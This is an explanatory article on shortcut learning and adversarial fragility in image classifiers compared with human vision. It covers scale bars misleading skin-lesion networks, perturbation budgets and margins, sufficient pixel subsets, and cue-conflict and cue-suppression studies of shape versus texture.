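# Shortcut learning and adversarial fragility in neural networks compared with human reasoning

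## What are shortcuts and adversarial examples, and what is claimed about people?

Shortcut learning and adversarial fragility are two kinds of failure in neural networks, the programs behind most current systems for recognising images and producing text. A network that has learned a shortcut gives correct answers by relying on a pattern that doesn't hold in other settings. An adversarially fragile network changes its answer when someone deliberately alters the input slightly, often by too little for a person to notice. Both failures are puzzling because the same networks can match human experts on ordinary tests. A common explanation for both is that networks rely on a few minimal cues where people weigh many factors, which makes the networks' answers easy to change.

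### A skin-cancer classifier and a ruler

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph of a mole, and returns a label, such as "benign" or "malignant". A neural network does this by passing the numbers that make up the image through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic over many rounds, until the outputs agree with the labels people gave to thousands of examples. *What is AI?*, an introduction for dermatologists (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020), explains how developers then test the network on data they held back from training. The network may return a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which a score counts as melanoma. A low threshold catches more melanomas (high sensitivity) but also raises more false alarms (low specificity). Esteva and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 127,463 images,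 and it did better on tests of this kind than the average of more than twenty dermatologists.

A cue is any property of an input that carries information about the right answer, whether or not a person would notice it. The colour and outline of a mole are cues to melanoma. A ruler at the edge of the photograph can also be a cue, presumably because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, describe an algorithm that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in its images of cancers.

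They give no figures, but a later experiment on a different network does. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. The team digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers, one design at a time, to pictures of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). On the original pictures, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as harmless. Four of the six designs reduced that to between 0% and 43.9%, so with the worst one the network called every harmless mole malignant. The network still detected the melanomas about as well as before.

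The lesions were the same in every set, so the bars caused the change. The network may have learned in training that bars go with melanoma, or some designs may simply have disturbed its score. Other collections contain cues that suggest a lesion is benign. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* describes a public archive of skin images in which about half of the benign pictures include a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. A network that learned "patch means benign" would be right every time a patch appeared in that archive.

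Such a rule does no harm as long as the test images come from the same source as the training images. It can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. If a clinic photographs every mole beside a ruler, the ruler does not help distinguish malignant moles from harmless ones, and a network that relies on it will raise alarms about healthy patients. Du‐Harpur and colleagues report how badly performance can drop on new data. The developers of one skin-lesion network had reported an area under the curve of 0.91, which means roughly that the network would score a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one 91% of the time. When another team tested it on a new collection of images, it diagnosed 29 out of 100 lesions correctly. The two figures measure different things, and a drop like this does not by itself show which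 cue failed, or that any single cue did.

### Rats, students and a definition

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing fine differences in colour, even though the rat's retina supports only crude colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint on the walls, and their apparent colour sense disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story is weak evidence, since the article's source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019. But it illustrates shortcut learning well, because the rats solved the task without the ability the experimenters thought they were measuring.

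Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. They distinguish shortcuts from two other kinds of rule that fit the training data. Overfitted rules fail even on new data from the same source. The rules the designers intended work on that data and also on data from other sources, where shortcuts fail.

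In a toy experiment, they trained a three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers changed the arrangement, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where the objects appeared rather than their shapes. The training pictures could not have corrected this, because location, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two classes. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the intended task. If the task had been to report the corner, shape would have been the shortcut. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned this shortcut.

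Geirhos and colleagues compare students to the rats. A student who memorizes the textbook can outscore a classmate who understands the period if the exam asks multiple-choice questions about facts such as the number of Hannibal's elephants. Educational researchers call this surface learning, and it tends to fail when the exam asks for essays. Animal psychologists describe a related effect called blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts it. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning seems to be common to learning systems in general, including biological ones.

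### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Definitions often add, as the one in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) does, that a person would still give the altered input its original label. In an example from the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), adding nearly imperceptible noise to an image of a panda changes the network's answer from "panda" to "wombat".

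Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for misleading images by changing a picture in whatever way most increased the network's error. The altered picture could also mislead a second network trained on a different subset of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Researchers at first attributed it to overfitting and to networks being highly nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, that is, like plain weighted sums. They also used this idea to produce adversarial examples quickly. In 2021, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* still found no consensus on the cause.

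The mathematical definition is still simple. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), it requires only that the distance between the original and altered inputs be very small. Researchers make "small" exact by setting a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, which they usually measure in one of two ways. L-infinity is the largest change to any single input value. L2 is the total length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

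Suppose an image has only three pixels, with brightness values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9).

- An attacker who lowers every pixel by 0.1 produces (0.1, 0.4, 0.8). The L-infinity size of this change is 0.1, and its L2 size is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.17.
- An attacker who lowers only the last pixel, by 0.3, produces (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). The change has size 0.3 on both measures.

The two measures differ greatly in real images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If each number changes by 0.01, the overall change has an L-infinity size of 0.01 but an L2 size of about 3.9.

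The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest point at which the model's decision changes. For example, a toy classifier adds up the three pixels and answers "malignant" when the sum exceeds 1.3. The image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) sums to 1.6, which is 0.3 above the threshold. The smallest change that makes the answer "benign" is to subtract 0.1 from each pixel, so the margin is 0.1 in L-infinity and about 0.17 in L2. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.11 can change the verdict, but one with a budget of 0.09 cannot. For any weighted sum that exceeds its threshold by s, the L2 margin is s divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the L-infinity margin is s divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Deep networks have no such simple formula, and researchers mostly estimate their margins by searching for nearby inputs that change the decision.

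Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change within the budget. If a network labels 90 images out of 100 correctly, and an attacker with a given budget can make it mislabel 50 of those, its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 40%. The figure is meaningful only for a stated budget, and it is easy to overstate because a weak attack can miss harmful changes that exist.

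The main defence is adversarial training. Throughout training, developers make adversarial examples against the network's current state and train it to label them correctly. This reduces the worst error that changes within the budget can cause, instead of the error on the unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an early version lowered one network's error rate on the test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

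### The few-cues account

Geirhos and colleagues write that models "select only a few predictive features instead of taking all evidence into account", which leads to unexpected failures. Training encourages this because it rewards any feature that separates the classes, so a network can learn to label cows without learning what a typical cow looks like. Once the network has found a simple predictor, the usual measure of error does little to drive further learning (later work calls this simplicity bias). In some experiments, a network's decision came to depend on one predictive pixel. Networks have missed cows on a beach and reported grazing sheep on an empty green hillside. People also recognise things faster in their expected surroundings, but their judgement suffers much less when those surroundings are missing.

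The article makes a weaker claim about adversarial examples, calling them "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. *Shortcuts*, a popular version that three of the article's authors wrote for The Gradient, drops the qualification and describes adversarial examples, biased models and failures on slightly changed inputs as instances of one phenomenon.

The few-cues account, in the form in which it usually circulates, makes three claims:

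1. Networks decide on few cues.
2. People weigh many cues when they make the same sort of judgement.
3. This difference is what makes networks easy to fool with tiny changes.

Even if networks use few cues and people use many, that difference may not explain why networks are fragile. One rival explanation is almost the opposite of the few-cues account. It holds that networks are fragile because they add up a very large number of weak cues, including non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary data but which a small perturbation can reverse. The flattering picture of people also needs its own evidence, which Geirhos and colleagues do not provide. They compare networks to students who cram, and the popular article ends by suggesting that networks may not be so different from lazy humans.

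### How many cues, and which ones

Much of the evidence for the few-cues account concerns which cues a network uses, but people often read it as evidence about how many it uses. In the experiment with stars and moons, the network used location, whereas a person would use shape. Both are single cues, and the network's only error was using the wrong one. A network can also make mistakes while using many cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as relying mostly on something like counting patches of texture. Such a network may use evidence from all over the picture and still call a cat an elephant if the cat has an elephant's skin.

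Counting the cues a model uses is also harder than it sounds. Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not fix the bias, because the model could infer gender from details like the names of women's colleges. The model could be described as using a single cue, gender, or dozens of words.

The network misled by scale bars must also have been using something about the lesions, because its area under the curve was 0.953 on clean pictures, which had no bar. Four bar designs sharply reduced its specificity, but only two significantly worsened its ranking of melanomas above harmless moles. With at least two of the four, the bar seems mainly to have raised all the scores, while the lesion still affected them. The test included only 23 melanomas and could have missed a real loss, so this is suggestive at most. But the results fit a network that adds a bad cue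 to several good ones better than they fit a network with one cue.

### Two failures that need not share a cause

Distribution shift and tiny deliberate changes look alike from outside, since both make a model with a good test score start giving wrong answers. Under distribution shift, nobody has picked the new data to defeat this particular model. The change can be large and obvious, and the model may still detect its cue correctly. For example, it may still detect rulers, but rulers no longer go with cancer. In an adversarial attack, the link between rulers and cancer is unchanged, but the attacker searches the enormous number of possible small changes for one that moves this model's score across its threshold.

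A model could have only one of these faults. A classifier that responded only to large, clear rulers would be useless in a clinic that photographs every mole beside a ruler. No invisible change would alter its answer, however, because an attacker would have to paint a ruler in or out. Another classifier might use only the colour and outline of the lesion and be accurate in every clinic, but its scores might lie so barely past the threshold that a faint change to the pixels would flip its answer.

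Geirhos and colleagues treat shortcuts and adversarial examples together because they regard an attack as a test on the worst possible data for a given model, which makes it an extreme case of distribution shift. They also cite work in which the invisible changes modify patterns that really do predict the label. A network that relied on such faint patterns could fail both when a new camera blurs them and when an attacker changes them. But classifying attacks as distribution shift doesn't establish that the two failures have the same cause. Kelly and colleagues, writing for clinicians, discuss them under separate headings, and their example of an attack doesn't mention a shortcut such as a ruler. In that example, a network called benign moles malignant after somebody added adversarial noise to the pictures or merely rotated them. If the two failures do share a cause, breaking a network's reliance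 on shortcuts should make it harder to attack, and making it more resistant to attack should help it in an unfamiliar hospital.

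## How little of an image does a classifier need?

If a network relies on a few small cues, it should not need most of an image. Researchers test this by removing parts of an image and checking whether the network still gives the same answer. Some networks keep almost all of their accuracy when 95% of every image is missing. It is less clear what this implies about how they classify complete images.

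### Removing pixels while confidence stays high

A sufficient input subset is a minimal part of an input that alone keeps the model's confidence in its decision at or above a set threshold. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea and a way to search for such subsets. Let f(x) be the network's confidence in its answer for an image x, and let τ be the required confidence, such as 99%. A set of pixels S is sufficient if f(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked. Masking replaces a pixel with its average value across the dataset, which should give the network as little information as possible.

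Checking every possible set of pixels would take far too long, so the method works backwards from the full image:

1. Take an image that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence.
2. Mask each pixel on its own and record the network's confidence without it.
3. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence does the least harm.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the whole image is blank, and keep a list of the order in which they went.
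5. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches 99% again. The restored pixels are the sufficient input subset.

The search continues until the image is blank because confidence can fall below 99% and then recover as more pixels are removed. Removing any single pixel from the final set pushes confidence below the threshold. A smaller set may still exist elsewhere in the image, since the search does not try every combination. Researchers can also mask the first set and look for another in what remains. In one beer review that a text network had classified as positive about aroma, they found three separate sets of words, each enough to produce that classification.

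The method is slow. One search takes about 525,000 runs of the network for an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and would take about 4 billion for a photograph of 299 by 299. A faster version removes 100 pixels at a time, using the network's gradient to estimate in a single calculation how masking each pixel would affect the confidence. The subsets it finds are still sufficient, but they may be larger than necessary.

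### Networks and people on five per cent of a picture

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), an overlapping team, applied both versions of the method to standard image collections in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used the original version on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as ships, birds and aeroplanes. For each image, they kept the 5% of pixels (about 51) that lasted longest in the backward search and masked the rest. On ImageNet, they used the faster version and kept 10%. They tested the original networks on these sparse images and trained new networks on them. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

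| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | Inception v3 on ImageNet (10% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Full images | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Full images | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.75% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

ResNet18, a convolutional network, lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when it saw only the selected pixels. With random pixels, it did no better than guessing among the ten classes. The subsets it needed for 99% confidence were even smaller, averaging 2.5% of the image, or about 26 pixels. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions where people see nothing meaningful.

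To check whether people could see anything meaningful in the sparse pictures, the team asked four volunteers to classify 100 of them. The volunteers got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people on full CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracy rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels visible and 68.2% with half visible. The test was small, and it was somewhat unfair to the volunteers because they saw no training pictures and the visible pixels were the ones that had mattered to a network.

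Inception v3, an older network for classifying photographs, needed on average about 9% of an ImageNet picture to reach 90% confidence. That is still about 8,000 pixels, and they often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table behind it, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were pixels of sky. These look like the background cues that led to the cow and sheep errors. The share of the picture needed varied between classes, from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. These figures can only cover pictures that the network already classified with 90% confidence, fewer than half of the validation images.

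### A subset can suffice without being all the model uses

A toy classifier adds up evidence from 100 pixels and answers "ship" if the total is at least 20. Masked pixels contribute nothing. In one picture, 60 pixels contribute +1 each and 40 contribute −1 each, so the total is exactly 20. The backward search first masks the 40 opposing pixels, because masking them raises the total. It then masks 40 of the supporting pixels, and the 20 that remain are a sufficient subset. Yet the classifier used all 100 pixels, and masking any one of the 60 supporting pixels in the full picture would have changed its answer.

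This picture contains three separate sufficient subsets of 20 pixels each, and reporting only the first would make the classifier look far more selective than it is. *What made you do this?* shows that, for weighted sums in general, the first subset contains the pixels that contribute most to the decision, and pixels that count against it never appear in any subset.

The real networks may behave similarly. On average, all three CIFAR-10 designs were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident on the selected 5% than on the full images. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overinterpretation. Confidence would also rise if the network had been using evidence against the class in the full image and the search had removed that evidence.

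The number of pixels is a poor measure of the number of cues. A blue background is one cue spread over hundreds of pixels, while a few dozen scattered pixels can sample the background, the object's colour and part of its outline. Which pixels remain also depends on how the search works. In ResNet20, they clustered along the bottom edge of the picture, but the cluster moved towards the centre when the team broke ties between equally unimportant pixels at random. With the faster search on CIFAR-10, the remaining pixels were again mostly near the edges. The team used only the faster search on ImageNet, where the remaining pixels also clustered along the borders. They read this as heavy reliance on backgrounds, but some of the pattern may come from the search.

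### Masked pictures are unlike any training picture

A network trained on ordinary photographs has had no training on images that are 95% blank, so its accuracy on random pixels is a poor measure of how much information those pixels hold. ResNet18 scored 10% on random subsets of pixels, but new networks of the same design scored 51% after training on such images. On ImageNet, training on random pixels raised accuracy on them from 0.75% to 64.5%.

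On ImageNet, the new networks did only about 7 percentage points better with selected pixels than with random ones. Random pixels did slightly better (85.4% against 83.7%) when an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's first five guesses. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another, so almost any scattered tenth of them preserves much of the scene. This partly explains why a network can classify a picture from a tenth of its pixels.

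Unfamiliar inputs create another problem, because the search may find masks that happen to trigger one particular network, much as an attacker searches for harmful changes. It can choose 51 of 1,024 pixels in an enormous number of ways, and it looks for one that keeps that network confident. Carter and colleagues contrast their subsets with adversarial examples because every kept pixel has its original value. But the masked pixels have changed, and the network responds to the whole image.

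In their transfer test, one ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, got 25.8% right on those pictures. VGG16 and ResNet20, which have different designs, got 27.5% and 29.2%. These last three networks all beat the 10% expected from guessing, so the subsets contain something other networks respond to as well. The team concludes that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the label and that each network learns to rely on different ones. The result fits equally well with the worry that each search exploits one network's peculiar reactions to nearly blank pictures.

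### Leakage from the choice of pixels

New networks trained on only the selected pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on test images prepared in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns and that the original network's confidence in them was not just miscalibration. But the original network's prediction determined which pixels were selected, so the new networks may be learning something other than what the pixels show.

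An extreme case makes the problem clear. Suppose a selection method keeps the top left corner of every picture that a network calls a cat and the bottom right corner of every picture it calls a dog. A new network could then learn to tell cats from dogs by where the visible pixels are, even if the corners themselves held no useful information. Researchers call this label leakage. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formal definition. A selection method has no label leakage if

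p(label | visible pixels) = p(label | visible pixels, selection method).

The visible pixels should support the same prediction whether this method chose them or a random draw left them visible. Someone who sees them should learn nothing more about the label from knowing that the method chose them.

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show that methods for explaining a model's decisions can make a class look likelier than it is by hiding evidence against it. In one of their illustrations, a patient's chance of returning to hospital is 55% based on the full discharge note, but appears to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies" from "pt denies chest pain". They also warn that a model retrained on selected features can predict the label from the locations of the missing features.

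As one precaution against this, Carter and colleagues had their search preserve confidence in the class the network had predicted, without ever using the true label. Jethani and colleagues prove that such a method can't leak the true label on average, meaning that an ideal predictor would never do better with the selected features than with all of them. But the method can still leak the predicted class. Because ResNet18's predictions are right about 95% of the time, a new network that learned only to recover them would also score about 95%.

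The supplement to *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports results relevant to how little of an image a classifier needs, although the paper does not use them to address that question. The researchers trained new networks on pixel subsets selected by a network with a different architecture.

| Pixels selected by | That network's accuracy on them | New network | New network trained on these pixels | Same design trained on full images |
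|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

The new networks' accuracy depends mostly on which network chose the pixels. ResNet20, which is about forty times smaller than ResNet18, does better on 5% of each picture than on the whole picture, provided that ResNet18 chose the 5%. The full picture includes everything in the sparse one, so the improvement must come from the selection, and ResNet18 has in effect already done part of the classification. These results don't establish whether the pixels' positions or their colours help, since ResNet18 may simply have removed distracting parts of the picture. In either case, the new networks' high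 accuracy is weak evidence about how much a classifier can learn from 5% of a photograph that wasn't selected by another network.

A cleaner test would train a single network on randomly masked images and then evaluate it on the selected pixels, as Jethani and colleagues recommend. The network would learn to handle missing pixels without learning the patterns of any particular selector. Carter and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of pixels, but they report those networks' results only on random subsets and full images.

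Networks that succeed on sparse images may not classify photographs the way ordinary networks do. The ResNet18 networks trained on selected pixels scored only 20.9% on full images. The team notes that full images are as unlike these networks' training data as sparse images are unlike an ordinary network's, and that the two kinds of network may rely on different features.

### Robust networks, ensembles and newer models

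Carter and colleagues also searched an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found pixel subsets that look just as meaningless to people. They conclude that adversarial robustness alone does not prevent overinterpretation. This bears on the claim that relying on few cues makes networks easy to fool, because this network resists small changes yet still reaches 99% confidence from scattered pixels. But they show only example pictures and give no average subset size for this network, so its subsets may be larger or smaller than those of ordinary networks.

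Two other measures did enlarge the subsets. One was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks scored 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and needed larger subsets than its individual members did. This could be because subsets transfer poorly between networks. If a handful of pixels is enough for only one member to classify an image confidently, the ensemble needs enough pixels for several members to do so, even if none has learned a more sensible cue.

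The other measure was input dropout, which blanks a random 20% of the pixels in every picture during both training and testing. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary test images by about one percentage point, to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions from 75.1% to 80.4%. The team suggests that dropping pixels disrupts spurious patterns. Training with missing pixels might also help a network handle noise in particular, without making it use more cues.

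Subset size does seem to be related to whether a network classifies a picture correctly. In all three designs, correctly classified pictures had larger sufficient subsets than misclassified ones. Overall confidence does not explain the difference, because confidence was lower on the misclassified pictures, which should have made their subsets larger.

All of these figures come from convolutional networks. The supplement also applies the faster search to a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and passes information between all of them. The transformer classified 83.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The sample subsets again look meaningless, but the supplement gives no average size.

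*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that current vision models still depend on a limited set of cues, so a model may recognise a swan by its head and fail when the head is hidden. The method finds regions whose removal pushes the model towards a competing class, covers them, and trains the model to give the original label anyway. The paper reports gains of 5.7% on ImageNet and 18.0% on ImageNet-R, a variant test set, for a transformer from CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. These gains suggest that the model had left useful evidence unused, although extra training on altered pictures can help for other reasons. They don't measure how little of a picture the model needs.

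### Minimal images in people

People can also recognise objects from very little of an image. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) repeatedly cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until more than half of the participants failed to identify the object. The last version that people still recognised is called a minimal image. A slight further reduction often made recognition fall sharply. The size of this drop, called the recognition gap, is the share of people who recognised the minimal image minus the share who recognised the slightly reduced version. If 90% recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.7.

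The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision models shown the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features critical for recognition that the models lacked.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) sets out to correct a flaw in this comparison. The crops marked the point at which people fail, and there was no reason to expect models to fail at the same point. The later study ran a similar cropping procedure on a network called BagNet-33, using the network's own responses to choose which crop to reduce next. The network's average recognition gap was 0.99. On a picture of glasses, its probability for the right answer fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in a single step. The network clearly failed abruptly too, although its gap is not on the same scale as the human one. The human figure is a share of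 a group whose members may fail at different steps, while the network's is one model's probability.

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, also found sudden failures in both people and networks, but they were much more prominent in networks. In many cases, a network classified one crop correctly but misclassified another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. These crops were often larger than the average human minimal image, so they usually contained more visual information than people need. People's own recognition differed only slightly between the crops that caused these abrupt network failures.

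A minimal image, like a sufficient input subset, shows what is enough for recognition but not everything that is used when the whole image is available. A person who can identify a horse from a small crop of its head does not ignore the rest of the horse when it is in view, and a network that can identify a ship from 26 pixels may also use many more when it has them. However, human minimal images are connected pieces of a scene, whereas a network can confidently classify scattered pixels that people mostly cannot identify.

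## Which cues do networks and people pick when several are available?

A photograph of a cat contains several cues to the right answer, such as the cat's outline, its fur and perhaps a sofa, and a correct answer does not show which of them was used. Researchers have tried to find out by making cues conflict, by removing one cue at a time, and by teaching people and networks new categories while controlling how well each cue predicts the answer. The results seem to disagree about which cues networks use, largely because the methods measure different things.

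### A cat with an elephant's skin

In a cue-conflict test, two cues point to different answers, and researchers record which one the response follows. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues ran the best-known version in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as a patch of elephant skin, all from 16 everyday categories. They then combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The team excluded 80 of the images from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

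One image combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It labelled the combined image "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

Ten people saw the same images for 200 or 300 milliseconds each (the paper gives both figures). Visual noise followed each image to limit how long the brain could process it, and participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The table shows how often people and four networks of the time chose the shape, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

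| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People found it hard to do otherwise. Ten more participants, whom the team told to ignore the texture, answered almost exactly as the first group had. Another ten were told to ignore the shape, and they still chose it in about 70% of cases, a figure that comes from Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

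Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture might be a shortcut for labelling ImageNet photographs. They attributed networks' preference for texture to the training images rather than the network's design, because the same design came to prefer shape after training on repainted photographs. In his doctoral thesis, *To err is human?* (2022), Geirhos wrote more bluntly that standard networks "simply exploit local image textures".

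The percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their labels instead of only the relevant ones. On average, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers matched neither. Kim and colleagues also measured how far 88 people agreed on what they saw in the images, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore favor shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

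### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise further objections to the test. The texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of shape (the "bottle" texture, for example, showed many bottles side by side). Style transfer spread the texture over the whole image, while the shape occupied only the middle, so a network that adds up evidence from every part of an image would receive more evidence for the texture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

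A control experiment in the original study supports the point about the background. Geirhos and colleagues filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. People still preferred shape, but the networks preferred texture less strongly than before.

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They took 50 ordinary photographs from each of 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time:

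- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 9 squares and shuffled them.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with 36 squares.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine surface detail but mostly keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw every photograph once, either unaltered or with one of these changes, and chose from written names instead of icons. The team tested twelve networks on the same pictures. The table gives each network's accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

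| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

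The ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled 36 squares, but only a fifth when they smoothed the texture. Shuffling should have done little harm if the network relied almost entirely on texture, since each square keeps its texture. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict result may have reflected this dependence.

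The comparison between cues is less secure than it looks because the changes were not equally strong. By the team's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape signal. Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated squares meet, and these could themselves confuse a network. In a further test on networks alone, the team suppressed two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour. This supports the team's ranking, although the "shape-only" pictures still contained some texture.

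Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids the problem of unequal strength. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost more accuracy than people did under every change, by 49 percentage points for local shape, 18 for texture, 13 for overall shape and 8 for colour. So the network depended on texture less than on local shape, but more than people did.

Training also made a large difference. The two ResNet-50 networks in the table have the same design, but modern training methods more than doubled relative accuracy on the pictures with 36 shuffled squares. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of these methods may resemble the test, because they hide or cut up parts of the training images. The cues a network depends on also vary with the kind of images it is trained on. Most of the ResNet-50 networks that the team trained on medical images did much worse without colour,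 and networks for aerial and satellite images depended much more on texture.

### Preference under conflict and dependence on a cue

A network can prefer one cue whenever two conflict and still classify images well without it. Suppose a classifier gives 4 points to the animal whose texture it detects and 3 points to the animal whose shape it detects, then names the animal with the most points if it has at least 2. This classifier follows texture when the two cues conflict, but it can still name the animal from shape alone when texture is missing.

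A classifier that gives 4 points for a matching texture and 3 for a matching shape will label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", and will follow texture whenever the two cues conflict. An ordinary elephant scores 7 points. Without its texture it still scores 3, which is enough for the classifier to identify it correctly, so the classifier can always prefer texture without depending on it.

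Raising the required minimum from 2 to 3.5 points doesn't change the result of the conflict test, because "elephant" still wins with 4. But an elephant without its texture now gets too few points, so the classifier has become fully dependent on texture.

Cue-conflict tests therefore show which cue has more influence when two disagree, while suppression tests show whether the remaining cues are enough to classify the image. ResNet-50 can follow texture in 78% of its decisions under conflict and still keep 80% of its accuracy when a filter weakens the texture. Burgert and colleagues add that a model may follow a cue in a conflict because that cue stands out in the image, even if another is more useful in ordinary photographs.

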